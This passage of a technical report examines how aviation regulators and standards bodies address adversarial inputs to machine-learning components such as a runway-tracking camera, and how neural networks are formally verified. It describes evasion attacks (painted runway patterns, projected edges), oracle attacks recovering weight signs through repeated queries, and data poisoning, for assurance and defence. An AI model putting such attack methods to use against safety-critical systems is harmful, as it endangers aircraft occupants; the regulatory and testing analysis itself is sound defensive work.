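A paper that EASA (2026) presented to Asia-Pacific aviation authorities in September follows the same pattern. It lists "robustness testing" under AI assurance and recommends that authorities ask whether the evidence covers "normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions". It places cyber threats and misuse under operational monitoring, to be detected and managed after deployment. Summaries like these leave out detail, so they are weak evidence that EASA has dropped adversarial test cases from the specifications themselves. But an applicant who read only the summaries would prepare for natural conditions such as fog, and not for an attacker searching for inputs that make the model fail.

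The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants a stricter standard. It told Halldale that it considers "black box" systems unsuitable on board if nobody can understand or track their inputs, processing and decisions. This would rule out the runway network whatever its test results. EASA's approach allows a network that nobody can trace weight by weight, provided that the developers state its domain and supply evidence of how it behaves there. Adversarial inputs show how much good test results can hide, which seems to support the pilots. But understanding a system only helps engineers find such weaknesses and does not remove them. The weighted sum, for example, is easy to fool even though anyone can follow every step of the calculation.

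EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 of the Concept Paper in June and took comments until 12 August. The draft extends the guidance to AI level 3, reinforcement learning (in which a model learns from rewards for its actions) and symbolic AI (which reasons from explicit knowledge).

The proposed issue may also relax the rules on assurance levels. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a personal essay on the document's opening chapters, describes a new concept of "net safety benefit", under which an applicant who shows that an AI system makes operations safer overall could lower the assurance level by one. The most catastrophic failure conditions would be excluded, the level could not fall below a set floor, and an EASA board would judge each case. Issue 02 permits no reduction for items inside a learned component.

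On that description, the runway camera might move from level B to level C, the highest level allowed under Issue 02. Whether it should depends partly on the risk of attacks. Suppose the camera prevents four runway excursions in ten million landings and causes one, a net reduction of three. That benefit disappears if attackers cause three more over the same number of landings, and records of normal operation cannot show whether they will.

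### The joint industry standard

ARP6983/ED-324, the standard that SAE International and EUROCAE are drafting, would be voluntary, like DO-178C. In August 2025, the two bodies described its seventh draft as a development assurance process centred on learning assurance, for crewed and uncrewed aircraft and ground-based air traffic systems. It covers models that learn offline from labelled examples and do not change in service. The first issue excludes human factors and information security.

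For aircraft, the draft stops at level C, as EASA does. For ground systems, the draft extends to software assurance level (SWAL) 2, the second highest of the four levels for air traffic software, while EASA's Issue 02 initially excludes SWAL 1 and 2. A supplier of a SWAL 2 air traffic tool could therefore follow the finished standard and still fall outside what EASA accepts.

Because the standard excludes information security, it is unclear whether it covers adversarial testing. The committee describes its process as a systematic way to limit "development errors and unintended behaviors", and a laboratory search for bad inputs is one way to find unintended behaviour, even if no attacker exists. An applicant could argue just as easily that inputs built to deceive are a security matter and therefore outside the standard. Both readings fit the published scope. It would help if the final text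 said explicitly whether the standard covers laboratory searches.

Both the standard and its companion report of use cases are behind schedule. After the first SAE ballot, EUROCAE opened the draft standard for 45 days of public comment in August 2025, and SAE planned a second ballot for March 2026. EUROCAE lists a committee meeting on 7 December, shortly before the year-end target for publication. The committee had planned the companion report for the second quarter of 2026, but the target is now 30 June 2027. If both documents meet their targets, the standard's first users will have no official examples for half a year. A second issue of the standard will add further techniques, such as reinforcement learning.

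### The FAA's principles

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) is a plan and sets no requirements. Its seven principles are for later rules and methods. The first is to work within the existing aviation system and use current requirements "except where they are found to be inadequate". Others are to proceed incrementally, start with lower-risk uses, and adopt industry standards where appropriate. The FAA also separates "learned" AI, such as the runway network, which stays fixed in service, from "learning" AI, which adapts, and wants different assurance methods for each.

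One FAA principle is to avoid personifying AI. Engineers are to treat it as an algorithm and leave responsibility with the designer. A manufacturer therefore could not excuse a wrong position reading as the network's misjudgement. If the network is vulnerable to painted panels, that vulnerability is part of the design the manufacturer has to defend.

None of the seven principles deals specifically with attackers or altered inputs, but the FAA's existing rules partly cover this gap. The agency points out that its rules on aircraft systems are already performance-based, so equipment must perform its intended function and must not introduce an unacceptable hazard, whatever technology it uses. A camera that a painted panel can mislead arguably already fails that test. However, the rules do not specify how thoroughly an applicant must search before concluding that no such panel exists, and the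 FAA itself writes that industry "lacks a method for the safety assurance of AI".

The sensitivity requirement that Bezzecchi and colleagues reported is the clearest later sign of what the agency will want. It would come closer to a pass mark than LM-13 does, because the applicant would have to set a numerical limit on sensitivity and show that the model meets it.

### The EU AI Act

Article 15(5) of the EU AI Act explicitly lists adversarial examples under cybersecurity, together with data poisoning and other attacks on a model. By contrast, machine-learning research on robustness covers undesired changes in a model's output from both adversarial and non-adversarial causes, according to *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a legal and technical analysis.

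Article 15 does not apply directly to aircraft. Aviation is among the sectors in Section B of the Act's first annex. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation that amended the Act in July, leaves little of the Act applicable to high-risk AI in those sectors beyond the classification rule in Article 6(1), a new Article 60a on testing, and Articles 102 to 112. Article 108, which has applied since 27 July 2026, amends the EU's basic aviation regulation so that lawmakers who adopt detailed rules on AI safety components must consider the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 15. The Omnibus added the same duty to seven other articles of the aviation regulation, with the wording that the requirements "shall be taken into account".

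This wording binds EASA and the European Commission, which must consider Article 15 when they write the rules that the manufacturer of the runway camera will have to meet. The manufacturer does not have to comply with Article 15 itself. "Taken into account" leaves the rule-makers a good deal of freedom, and they could decide that tests in the style of LM-13 are enough. They would find it harder to defend aviation rules that did not address adversarial examples at all.

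The runway camera would clearly count as a safety component, because the amended definition includes any component whose failure or malfunction endangers health and safety, even one meant to guide the aircraft rather than protect it. The classification rule applies to such products only from 2 August 2028. Before then, Article 60a lets member states permit trials in real-world conditions to check AI in Section B products against Articles 8 to 15. A manufacturer could in principle use such a trial to test the camera against Article 15 before any aviation rule requires it, though the trial would also have to comply with aviation law.

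*prEN 18282*, a draft European standard on the cybersecurity of AI systems from CEN/CLC/JTC 21, is to supply the technical detail behind Article 15(5). The committee sent it out for comment in May 2026, and publication is planned for January 2027. The draft defines an adversarial example as an input with a "small perturbation compared to a typical or expected input" that causes significantly different and unwanted behaviour. This is close to the usual research meaning but far from EASA's. The painted panel is a small perturbation if measured by the area it covers, but a large one if measured by the change to any one pixel. The draft can cover it either way, because its broader term "model evasion" includes any attack that alters a system's correct behaviour on specific inputs.

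The draft has one clause on measures against such attacks and another on adversarial testing. The testing clause has separate headings for choosing the relevant attacks, designing the tests and stating assumptions about the attacker's knowledge. LM-13 has no counterpart to the heading on assumptions, although they can determine the result. An attacker who has the unit's weights can calculate the worst picture at once. Someone who can only feed pictures to a copy of the unit has to change one pixel at a time and watch the reading. A change of one grey level moves the reading by a tenth of a millimetre, so if the unit displays tenths of a millimetre, 307,201 pictures reveal the sign of every weight. If it rounds to the nearest metre, changing single pixels usually reveals nothing. A test report is hard to interpret if it omits which of these attackers the testers assumed.

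The CEN/CLC/JTC 21 draft standard "does not provide guarantees against all possible attacks", and where a technique is not reasonably attainable, a provider may use and justify another measure. This is reasonable for most products, but it does not fit easily with a safety assessment that limits how often a failure condition may occur, because an "appropriate" level of resilience does not translate into a failure rate. If aviation rule-makers borrow from the draft, they will probably find its questions about attackers more useful than its criterion for how much resilience is enough.

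### Who asks for what

The table uses "binding" only for law in force. The levels are assurance levels except where it states otherwise.

| Document | Status | What it asks about altered inputs | Levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASA, Concept Paper Issue 02 | Guidance | Stability under noise across the ODD (LM-12); adversarial test cases for the trained model, without a pass mark (LM-13) | C and below at first; D for unsupervised learning |
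| EASA, NPA 2025-07 | Proposed | Verification of robustness, in EASA's public summaries | Limited criticality at first; AI levels 1 and 2 |
| EASA, Concept Paper Proposed Issue 03 | Proposed guidance | Extends the framework to more techniques | Adds AI level 3; possible one-level reduction for net safety benefit |
| SAE International and EUROCAE, ARP6983/ED-324 | Draft voluntary standard | Limits on unintended behaviour; information security out of scope | Up to C; up to SWAL 2 on the ground |
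| FAA, Roadmap | Plan | Existing performance-based rules first | Lower-risk uses first |
| AI Act, Article 15(5) through Article 108 | Binding on rule-makers | Cybersecurity measures against adversarial examples, to be "taken into account" | AI safety components; no assurance levels |
| CEN/CLC/JTC 21, prEN 18282 | Draft standard | Adversarial testing with assumptions about the attacker's knowledge | High-risk AI systems; no assurance levels |

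## Whether malicious inputs belong to safety or security rules

Aviation authorities handle deliberate electronic attacks under separate requirements, which they call airworthiness security. According to RTCA's *Airworthiness Security Methods and Considerations* (2018), existing safety processes "have not had to consider intentional disruption".

Starting with the Boeing 787, the FAA has imposed such requirements on every new airliner project through special conditions, which are rules for a single design. The FAA's *Equipment, Systems, and Network Information Security Protection* (2024) proposed a permanent rule because the agency had found its existing regulations, including section 25.1309, "inadequate and inappropriate" for the vulnerabilities of connected aircraft. EASA had added equivalent provisions to its certification specifications in 2020. The *2025 Civil Aviation Cyber Security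 Annual Report* (2025), from the US manufacturers' trade body, the Aerospace Industries Association, expected the US rule in the second half of 2026, but Chemical Facility Security News (2026), a blog on security regulation, reported on 1 June that the FAA had not yet sent it for White House review.

The FAA proposes nothing similar for small aeroplanes and helicopters, where it considers the general safety rules sufficient. An attack on the runway camera would therefore come under the safety rules in a helicopter but under a security condition in an airliner.

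### How a security assessment works

EASA accepts two joint guides from RTCA and EUROCAE. DO-326A/ED-202A lists the security activities, and DO-356A/ED-203A gives methods for them. EASA's *AMC 20-42 Airworthiness information security risk assessment* (2020) outlines the process. The first guide has a successor, EUROCAE's *ED-202B Airworthiness Security Process Specification* (2024), and a revision of AMC 20-42 was under way, according to RTCA's *June 2025 SC 216 Meeting Minutes Approved* (2026).

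Suppose an airport is repairing its runway and has painted a temporary centreline. The camera unit receives a data link message giving the temporary line's distance from the permanent one, and corrects its reading by that amount. An attacker sends a forged message that puts the line ten metres too far to the left.

The analysts begin with the security environment, meaning their assumptions about people and systems outside the aircraft, such as who can transmit on the data link. They list the assets an attacker might target, here the camera unit and its runway data, and trace every path to them. This work produces a set of threat scenarios. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Protection of Aircraft Systems from Intentional Unauthorized Electronic Interactions* (2023), which covers small aeroplanes, defines a threat scenario as the combination of attacker, route, vulnerabilities, operating conditions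 and resulting effects. ASTM calls the effect on the aircraft a "threat condition", the counterpart of a failure condition. In this case, the threat condition is the autopilot steering ten metres to the left with no warning. The safety assessment has already rated that outcome hazardous, and the security analysts use the same severity scale.

The two assessments part at the next step. A safety engineer would estimate how often the condition occurs. An attack has no failure rate, so the security analysts estimate how hard it is, given the protection already in place. The security firm's guide Pen Test Partners' *Aviation Cyber Security* lists three factors:

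- the knowledge needed to prepare, from public information to insider knowledge;
- the window of opportunity, from any time to certain phases of flight;
- the skill and tools needed to carry the attack out.

The protection then scores between 0 (none) and 30 (very high). For the forged message, the format may be public and the radio cheap, but the attacker has to transmit shortly before the landing.

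Severity and difficulty together determine whether the risk is acceptable. The threshold also depends on the aircraft. In EASA's example, a threat with a major effect may be unacceptable on a large aeroplane but acceptable on a large helicopter. If the risk is too high, the applicant adds a security measure, such as a digital signature that the unit checks before using the message. The analysts then repeat the assessment until every remaining risk is acceptable.

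The applicant also has to show that the measures work. EASA expects a combination of analysis, inspections, reviews and "security-oriented robustness testing", as well as tests from the viewpoint of a potential adversary "when necessary". The latter are the nearest equivalent to an adversarial search. After approval, the applicant should keep assessing unforeseen threats and notify operators and the authority if one is unacceptable.

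### Security assurance levels

Security measures have their own assurance levels (SALs), from 0 to 3. The Aerospace Industries Association's *Considering Security of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Essential in Aviation* (2024) describes them as analogous to DALs, because both require more work for more severe outcomes. But Pen Test Partners warn against confusing the two. The main difference, as Wind River's *A Security Strategy for Avionics Systems* explains, is that a SAL belongs to a security measure and rates confidence that the measure will withstand an attack.

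| | DAL | SAL |
|---|---|---|
| Scale, lowest to highest | E to A | 0 to 3 |
| Applies to | A function and the items that perform it | Each security measure |
| Purpose | Enough rigour to keep development errors from contributing to a hazard | Enough confidence that the measure resists attack |
| Forged-message example | B for the camera function | A level for the signature check |

The network has no SAL in this example, because it is the asset and the signature check is the measure. This works as long as a barrier can be placed between the attacker and the network. A painted panel reaches the network through the lens, just as the runway does, and a signature check cannot tell a genuine scene from a doctored one. The applicant could still rely on a monitor, a second source of position, or the network's own resistance to such inputs. In the last case, the network becomes a security measure,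 and the applicant has to justify a level of confidence in it. EASA's LM-13 offers little help with that, since it has no pass mark.

### Three attacks and one definition

The process applies only to an "intentional unauthorised electronic interaction". RTCA defines this as "a circumstance or event with the potential to affect the aircraft" because someone without permission has accessed, used, disclosed, blocked, disrupted, changed or destroyed "information and/or aircraft system interfaces". The definition includes malware, forged data and the effects of external systems, but excludes "physical attacks or electromagnetic disturbance".

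Other versions differ by a few words that matter for a camera. EUROCAE's *Airworthiness Security Process Specification* (2014), the text of ED-202A, covers only "electronic information or electronic aircraft system interfaces", and excludes electromagnetic jamming, whereas RTCA excludes disturbance. The FAA omits "electronic". It excludes "physical attacks such as electromagnetic jamming" in a footnote, but "physical attacks or electromagnetic jamming" in its main text.

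Every version of the security rules covers a forged data link message and an attack that alters image data on its way from the camera to the neural network. They may not all cover a false satellite signal. ASTM exempts services from trusted providers and gives satellite navigation as an example, so the assessment of a small aeroplane could leave out a false signal to the second position source. For airliners, the FAA lists satellite navigation data among the sources of vulnerability.

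Suppose somebody paints a pattern on the runway without permission. The act is deliberate and can affect the aircraft, but paint is not electronic information, so EUROCAE's wording does not cover the attack. Under RTCA's wording, an applicant or an authority could argue that runway markings are information and that the painter has modified them. The exclusion of physical attacks probably defeats this argument, although the drafters of the exclusion may have had other acts in mind. The FAA's examples of physical security problems are improper maintenance, contaminated fuel and cut wires, all done by people with access to the aircraft, whereas the painter never goes near it.

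The third attacker stands beside the approach path and projects a false runway edge into the camera. Light is electromagnetic radiation, so RTCA's exclusion of "electromagnetic disturbance" could put this attack outside the security rules too, although engineers usually use that phrase to mean radio and electrical interference. If only jamming is excluded, a beam that blinds the camera might still be excluded because it denies the camera a signal, but a projected runway edge gives the camera a false signal, which is closer to forged data. The lens is also arguably an aircraft system interface that the attacker is using without permission, which would bring the attack under the security rules.

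An applicant for a small aeroplane might avoid the question. Under the 2023 edition of ASTM's security practice, since replaced by a 2025 edition, a design with no external connectivity needs only "a simple statement of non-applicability". A sealed camera unit might qualify, although the practice also covers any information that flows into the aeroplane, which includes images. For threats whose effects are major or less, the applicant can stop at a preliminary assessment. EASA currently limits learned components to level C, the level for major effects, so many of the components it would accept could skip the full security assessment under a practice of this kind.

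For the attacks that fall outside, RTCA points to aviation security, which covers airport fences, patrols and passenger screening and is the subject of Annex 17 to the international civil aviation convention. In the United States, the FAA leaves people with physical access to aircraft to other federal agencies, and the obvious candidate is the Transportation Security Administration (TSA). Responsibilities there are unsettled even for electronic attacks. GAO's *Aviation Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by the US Congress's auditors, found that the FAA had defined roles for carrying out its cybersecurity goals but the TSA had not.

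A clear owner would solve only part of the problem. An airport can stop people from painting patterns on the runway, but it has less control over a field under the approach path and cannot order a manufacturer to retrain a network. The safety rules could apply to the manufacturer, but the FAA's definition of external events excludes sabotage. The painted pattern may therefore fall outside the safety assessment because it is deliberate, and it may also fall outside the security assessment because it is physical.

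### EASA's three security objectives

EASA's Concept Paper narrows this gap. Its information security guidance also starts from unauthorised electronic interaction, but its description of attacks on a model does not depend on the attacker's route.

Under objective IS-01, the applicant identifies, for each AI-based system and its data sets, the information security risks that affect safety, including threats specific to machine learning. EASA suggests considering data poisoning, evasion attacks (which rely on small changes to the input), and oracle attacks (in which the attacker feeds the model carefully crafted inputs and studies the outputs).

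An oracle attack can expose trade secrets, and EASA warns that it can also prepare the way for the other two attacks. The previous section described an oracle attack in which a person recovered the sign of every weight from 307,201 pictures. Anyone with a second-hand camera unit could do this in a workshop, where the aircraft's network security has no effect.

Under IS-02, the applicant documents how it will reduce these risks, with controls specific to machine learning. EASA refers to a list that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, published in 2021. Under IS-03, the applicant verifies that the controls reduce the risks to an acceptable level. EASA's example for poisoning is STRIP, which overlays other pictures on an input and checks whether the model's label changes. A label that stays the same under every overlay suggests that a hidden trigger is controlling it. The runway network outputs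 a number instead of a label, so its developers would have to adapt the technique.

For evasion attacks, EASA refers back to the adversarial test cases of LM-13, so the security and robustness objectives depend on the same tests. The applicant still has to decide whether to treat the results as security or robustness evidence, because a monitor can make up for weak robustness evidence but not for an unmet security objective.

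EASA concedes that "no commonly recognised protection measures" have proved effective in all cases, and that the initial protection of a learned component "may degrade more rapidly" than that of standard aviation technology. The scoring of attack difficulty suggests how this could happen. Making the first painted panel requires an expert with a copy of the network, but once the pattern is public, anyone with a stencil can try it, and difficulty is no longer a reason to accept the risk. EASA therefore wants these systems to be "resilient and capable of failing safely and securely" under unforeseen attacks.

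### Should the standards join the two?

The Aerospace Industries Association asked SAE International and EUROCAE to include security in the first issue of their machine-learning standard. In a 2024 paper with contributions from security specialists at GE Aerospace, Boeing, Honeywell and Northrop Grumman, the association argued that standards bodies were working on unintentional errors and "not considering protections against intentional errors and attacks". Regulators demand evidence that a system has no vulnerabilities that affect safety, and the association argued that without guidance an applicant may be unable to produce it.

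The paper deals better with attacks on training than with attacks in flight. It lists poisoned data, deliberately introduced bias, extraction of the model, and ways of bypassing the model entirely as threats, but omits altered pictures that the model processes and gets wrong. The association also expects existing processes to deal with most vulnerabilities in code that handles external inputs. That is reasonable for a program that crashes on a malformed file, but the runway network's code runs correctly even when the network misreads a picture of the painted panel.

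SAE International and EUROCAE kept security out of the first issue. In July 2025, seventeen months after the paper, their committee approved a subgroup, SG9, on the security of AI-based aircraft and air traffic systems. According to the two organisations, SG9 covers initial approval and maintenance, and its first tasks were to write a charter, consult the authorities and other standards committees, and analyse the gaps in current guidance. There is little visible output so far. EUROCAE lists a draft report on information security concerns for AI-based systems, presumably the subgroup's work, with a target date of 31 December 2026. In December 2025 the Aerospace Industries Association noted the new subgroup but wrote that "cybersecurity needs more attention".

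A report on concerns is an early step toward a standard. If the same committee meets its current target, it will have taken more than five years to get from its general statement of concerns to a standard. At that pace, a security standard for learned components would appear in the early 2030s.

There is a reasonable case for keeping the safety and security arguments in separate documents. A safety assessment uses rates that engineers can measure or calculate, and a guess about attackers would make any total that included it less reliable. The safety evidence for a frozen design can remain valid for years, but a security assessment needs revision whenever a new attack appears. If the two were combined, each revision would reopen the whole approval. Separate documents also let many people review the safety case, which benefits from the scrutiny, without showing them all a list of working attacks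 on a landing camera.

These reasons hold well for the forged message, which security specialists can stop without knowing anything about neural networks. They are weaker for the painted pattern, because the defect is in the network, and tyre marks or patches of snow might conceivably trigger it without an attacker. A security team would tend to look for a barrier against the attack, and a machine-learning team might test only natural scenes. The safety and security cases could stay separate if the teams shared their findings. The machine-learning engineers would search for bad inputs of any origin, and the security analysts would rate how hard each one is to deliver. This would not require a new framework, because EUROCAE already intends its security process for use alongside the safety and software standards.

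*AI-DAL* (Cox, 2024) goes further and proposes security levels for AI in every industry, with the same structure as DALs. A system's level depends on the worst harm that its total failure could do to people and society, to the organisation that runs it, or to larger systems that contain it.

| AI-DAL | Consequences of failure, in brief |
|---|---|
| A | Physical harm to people, up to death; social, legal or financial collapse |
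| B | Significant economic, social or emotional harm; failure of mission-critical systems |
| C | Economic, social or emotional harm; failure of non-critical systems or of the organisation |
| D | Inconvenience; costs of recovery; theft of a model or data |
| E | None |

The scale hardly distinguishes between aircraft components. Any physical harm means level A, and even a major failure condition can involve injuries, so nearly all components at DAL A, B and C would receive AI-DAL A. The runway camera and the sealed gearbox sensor would get the same level, although the camera is much easier to attack. Cox leaves out the likelihood and type of attack to keep the method simple and to let regulators adjust the required protections as threats change. DALs also leave out likelihood, but each DAL comes with objectives, whereas Cox attaches no requirements to any AI-DAL. Cox calls for a certification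 plan and traceable records of compliance but leaves their content for later work.

### The same question for cars

Carmakers face the same problem, for example when someone puts a sticker on a stop sign. Their standards separate hazards by cause. ISO 26262 covers faults in electronics and software. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a fault, such as when low sun confuses a camera, and ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, adapts both standards to AI. ISO/SAE 21434 covers attacks and rates their risk by combining impact with feasibility, much as the aviation guides do. In countries that apply UN Regulation No. 155, including EU members and Japan, a manufacturer legally needs a certified cybersecurity management system to get a vehicle type approved.

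ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity threats, so automotive rules separate safety from security in roughly the same way as aviation rules. Unlike aviation's security rules, ISO/SAE 21434 does not exclude physical attacks, and one of its rating methods treats an attack that needs physical access as less feasible. The example threats in Regulation No. 155 include interference with short-range wireless systems or sensors. A carmaker can therefore assess a projector aimed at a camera without first deciding whether light is an electromagnetic disturbance. The sticker is harder to classify because it touches neither the car nor its data, and engineers could treat it as a weakness in perception or as an attack.

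Aviation authorities could go further with a small amendment to their definition, naming false inputs to sensors alongside forged data. The applicant's risk assessment would then include both the projector and the painted pattern, and analysts would rate the difficulty of these attacks as they would for any other.

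## Mathematical proof that small changes cannot alter the output

Formally verifying a neural network means proving that it has a stated property for every input in a defined set. For the runway camera, the set could be every picture that differs from a test picture by at most two grey levels at each pixel, and the property could be that the reading changes by no more than five metres. Such a proof keeps its value as attackers improve, unlike a record of failed attacks.

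A verification tool looks for a counterexample, an input in the set that breaks the requirement. It finds one, proves that none exists, or runs out of time.

For the simplified weighted-sum network, the proof takes one line. Its gain is 30.72 metres per grey level, so the five-metre limit holds only up to an ε of 0.16. The proof is harder for real networks because they use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), a function that replaces negative values with zero. A small change to the picture can switch a ReLU node between passing on its sum and outputting zero.

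### A proof worked by hand

A network with two inputs and two ReLU nodes is small enough to verify on paper:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 0.5)

y = 2h₂ − h₁

The value of y must stay above 0. At x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.4, h₁ is 0.2, h₂ is 0.5 and y is 0.8.

Suppose each input may change by up to 0.1. The method that needs the least computation, interval bounds, calculates the lowest and highest value each quantity could take. Here x₁ lies between 0.5 and 0.7 and x₂ between 0.3 and 0.5, so h₁ lies between 0 and 0.4 and h₂ between 0.3 and 0.7. The output is lowest when h₂ is low and h₁ is high, which proves without any search that y ≥ 2 × 0.3 − 0.4 = 0.2.

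With an ε of 0.15, h₁ lies between 0 and 0.5 and h₂ between 0.2 and 0.8, so the same calculation gives only y ≥ 2 × 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.1. The proof fails even though the network has no fault, since the true minimum of y is 0.2. h₁ reaches 0.5 only when x₁ is at its highest value and x₂ at its lowest, while h₂ falls to 0.2 only when both are at their lowest. These conditions cannot occur together, but the calculation combines them because interval bounds treat the two nodes as independent.

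Linear bounds lose less because they keep each quantity as a formula in the inputs. The sum inside h₂ is always positive, so h₂ equals x₁ + x₂ − 0.5 exactly. The sum inside h₁ runs from −0.1 to 0.5, and over that range the ReLU lies on or below a straight line:

h₁ ≤ ⅚ (x₁ − x₂ + 0.1).

Substituting both into the formula for y gives a lower bound on y. The bound's minimum value, 0.15 at x₁ = 0.45 and x₂ = 0.25, is enough for a proof.

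The verifier can close the remaining gap by treating the two behaviours of h₁ separately. If x₁ is at least x₂, then y = x₁ + 3x₂ − 1, which is at least 0.2. If x₁ is smaller than x₂, then h₁ is 0 and y = 2x₁ + 2x₂ − 1, which is at least 0.4. The inputs x₁ = 0.45 and x₂ = 0.25 produce 0.2, so 0.2 is the exact minimum.

| Method | Lower bound on y, ε = 0.10 | Lower bound on y, ε = 0.15 | Proves the requirement for ε below |
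|---|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.133 |
| Linear bounds | 0.4 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| Splitting into cases | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The requirement does fail at an ε of 0.25, because the inputs 0.35 and 0.15 give y = −0.2. An applicant whose tool reports "not proved" therefore has to find out whether the network violates the requirement or the bound is too loose to prove that it complies.

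### Exact methods and how hard the problem is

An exact method always ends with a proof or a counterexample if it has enough time. Vidot and colleagues divide the techniques for verifying robustness into formal methods and optimisation methods.

A common formal method uses a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, a program that combines logical reasoning with arithmetic. The engineer gives it the network's equations, the input ranges and the opposite of the requirement, here y ≤ 0. If the solver shows that no values satisfy all of these at once, the requirement holds.

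Among the optimisation methods, mixed-integer programming adds a yes-or-no variable for every node that could switch. For h₁ at an ε of 0.15, with *z* standing for x₁ − x₂ and *a* for the new variable, the conditions are

h₁ ≥ 0, h₁ ≥ *z*, h₁ ≤ 0.5*a*, and h₁ ≤ *z* + 0.1(1 − *a*).

Setting *a* to 0 forces h₁ to be 0, and setting it to 1 forces h₁ to equal *z*. The solver then finds that the smallest possible y is 0.2.

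A branch-and-bound tool first tries quickly computed linear bounds on the whole set. If they fail, it splits one node into its two behaviours, or cuts an input range in half, and tries again on each part. If 300 nodes could switch, there are 2³⁰⁰ combinations of behaviours, about 10⁹⁰, but a bound that settles one branch also settles every combination below it.

No known method is fast on every network. Katz and colleagues showed in 2017 that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. A proposed counterexample can be checked quickly by running the network on it, but a network can encode any problem from a large family of hard ones. This family includes 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of three-part clauses. For the clause "*a* or *b* or not *c*", a node computing ReLU(*c* − *a* − *b*) gives 1 when the clause is false and 0 when it is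 true, as long as the inputs are 0 or 1. Two more nodes per variable can detect any input that is neither 0 nor 1. The network can then reach a certain output exactly when the 3-SAT problem has a solution.

Researchers used to add that the worst cases must take exponential time, based on an unproved assumption called the Exponential Time Hypothesis. That assumption is false. Lance Fortnow discussed its refutation in *The Exponential Time Refutation*, an October 2026 post on the blog Computational Complexity. Scott Aaronson (2026) describes the result as an algorithm, found by an OpenAI model, that solves 3-SAT with *n* variables in roughly exp(*n*/√log *n*) time. This still grows faster than any fixed power of *n*, so it does not make large networks easy to verify. It remains an open question, known as P versus NP, whether a fast method exists for all NP-complete problems.

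### Collision avoidance and engine wear

The best-known aviation example is ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. According to *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018), the FAA was exploring a version made of 45 networks, each with five inputs and 300 ReLU nodes in six layers. The inputs describe the positions and motion of the two aircraft. Each network scores every possible turn advisory, and the system issues the advisory with the lowest score. The networks replace a very large table of rules, and *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) compares this to compressing the table.

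In 2017, Katz and colleagues checked ten properties of these networks with Reluplex, an SMT-based tool they had built that splits a ReLU node only when necessary. One such property might require that the network never report "clear of conflict" when an intruder is close and straight ahead. Each property covers a whole region of encounters, whereas local robustness covers only inputs near one test point. The early runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. A later project used Reluplex to look for regions in which the advice should stay the same. It proved 125 regions safe against any wrong advisory and 52 safe against particular ones, and it found adversarial inputs that collision-avoidance experts confirmed as real.

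Verification tools now check the same properties routinely. The 2026 edition of VNN-COMP, an annual contest for these tools, allowed 116 seconds per question. Three tools answered all 186 ACAS Xu questions, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), and the winner needed about two seconds for many of them. Of the 186 properties, 139 held and 47 did not.

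Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, adds bounding methods and parallel search to the constraint solving, according to *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024). Liu, Cofer and Osipychev applied it to a Boeing collision avoidance network in a study presented at the 2023 NASA Formal Methods symposium. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023), a Collins Aerospace talk, reports two results. Marabou confirmed that the aircraft always turns away from an intruder flying in the same direction less than 2,750 metres away. It also found an unintended behaviour, in which the aircraft does not turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance.

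Marabou found that fault only because the analysts asked about oncoming intruders. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* reports that many of its author's colleagues think specification is harder than verification and that "the hard part is asking the right questions".

Collins Aerospace also worked with EASA on a network that estimates how much service life an aircraft part has left. EASA considers formal methods promising but local. Collins gave VNN-COMP three versions of the network, with 400 to 800 sensor values as inputs. Some questions concern local robustness when 2 to 16 of the inputs change by 5% to 40%. Others concern monotonicity, such as the requirement that signs of greater wear never lengthen the estimate. Seven tools answered all 62 questions in 2026, with 45 proofs and 17 counterexamples. A developer could use the counterexamples to repair the network long before certification.

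### Larger networks and pictures

α,β-CROWN, developed by a team led at the University of Illinois, won VNN-COMP in both 2025 and 2026. It uses a graphics processor to compute linear bounds, then applies branch and bound. In 2026 it solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that it solved 2,575 of about 2,700 problems the year before, when the set was smaller. The table gives its proofs and counterexamples for some of the problem sets.

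| Network | Parameters | Inputs | Questions | 2025: proved / refuted | 2026: proved / refuted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 139 / 47 | 139 / 47 |
| Remaining service life | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 | 62 | 39 / 23 | 45 / 17 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 125 / 0 | 123 / 0 |
| CIFAR-100 picture classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 100 / 29 | 127 / 33 |
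| VGG-16 picture classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 17 / 1 | 18 / 0 |
| Collins Aerospace benchmark | 1.8 million | 1.2 million | 6 | 0 / 6 | 0 / 6 |

The largest network in the contest, VGG-16, has 138 million parameters, and α,β-CROWN settled every question about it in both years. But some of those questions allowed only one pixel to change, which leaves most of the network nearly fixed. The vision transformers are about two thousand times smaller, yet more than a third of the questions about them went unanswered, even though each pixel could change by only one grey level. The number of parameters is therefore a poor guide to what a tool can prove, because the type of network, the number of inputs that may change and the size of the change all matter. The Collins Aerospace benchmark has the most inputs, and every answer on it was a counterexample.

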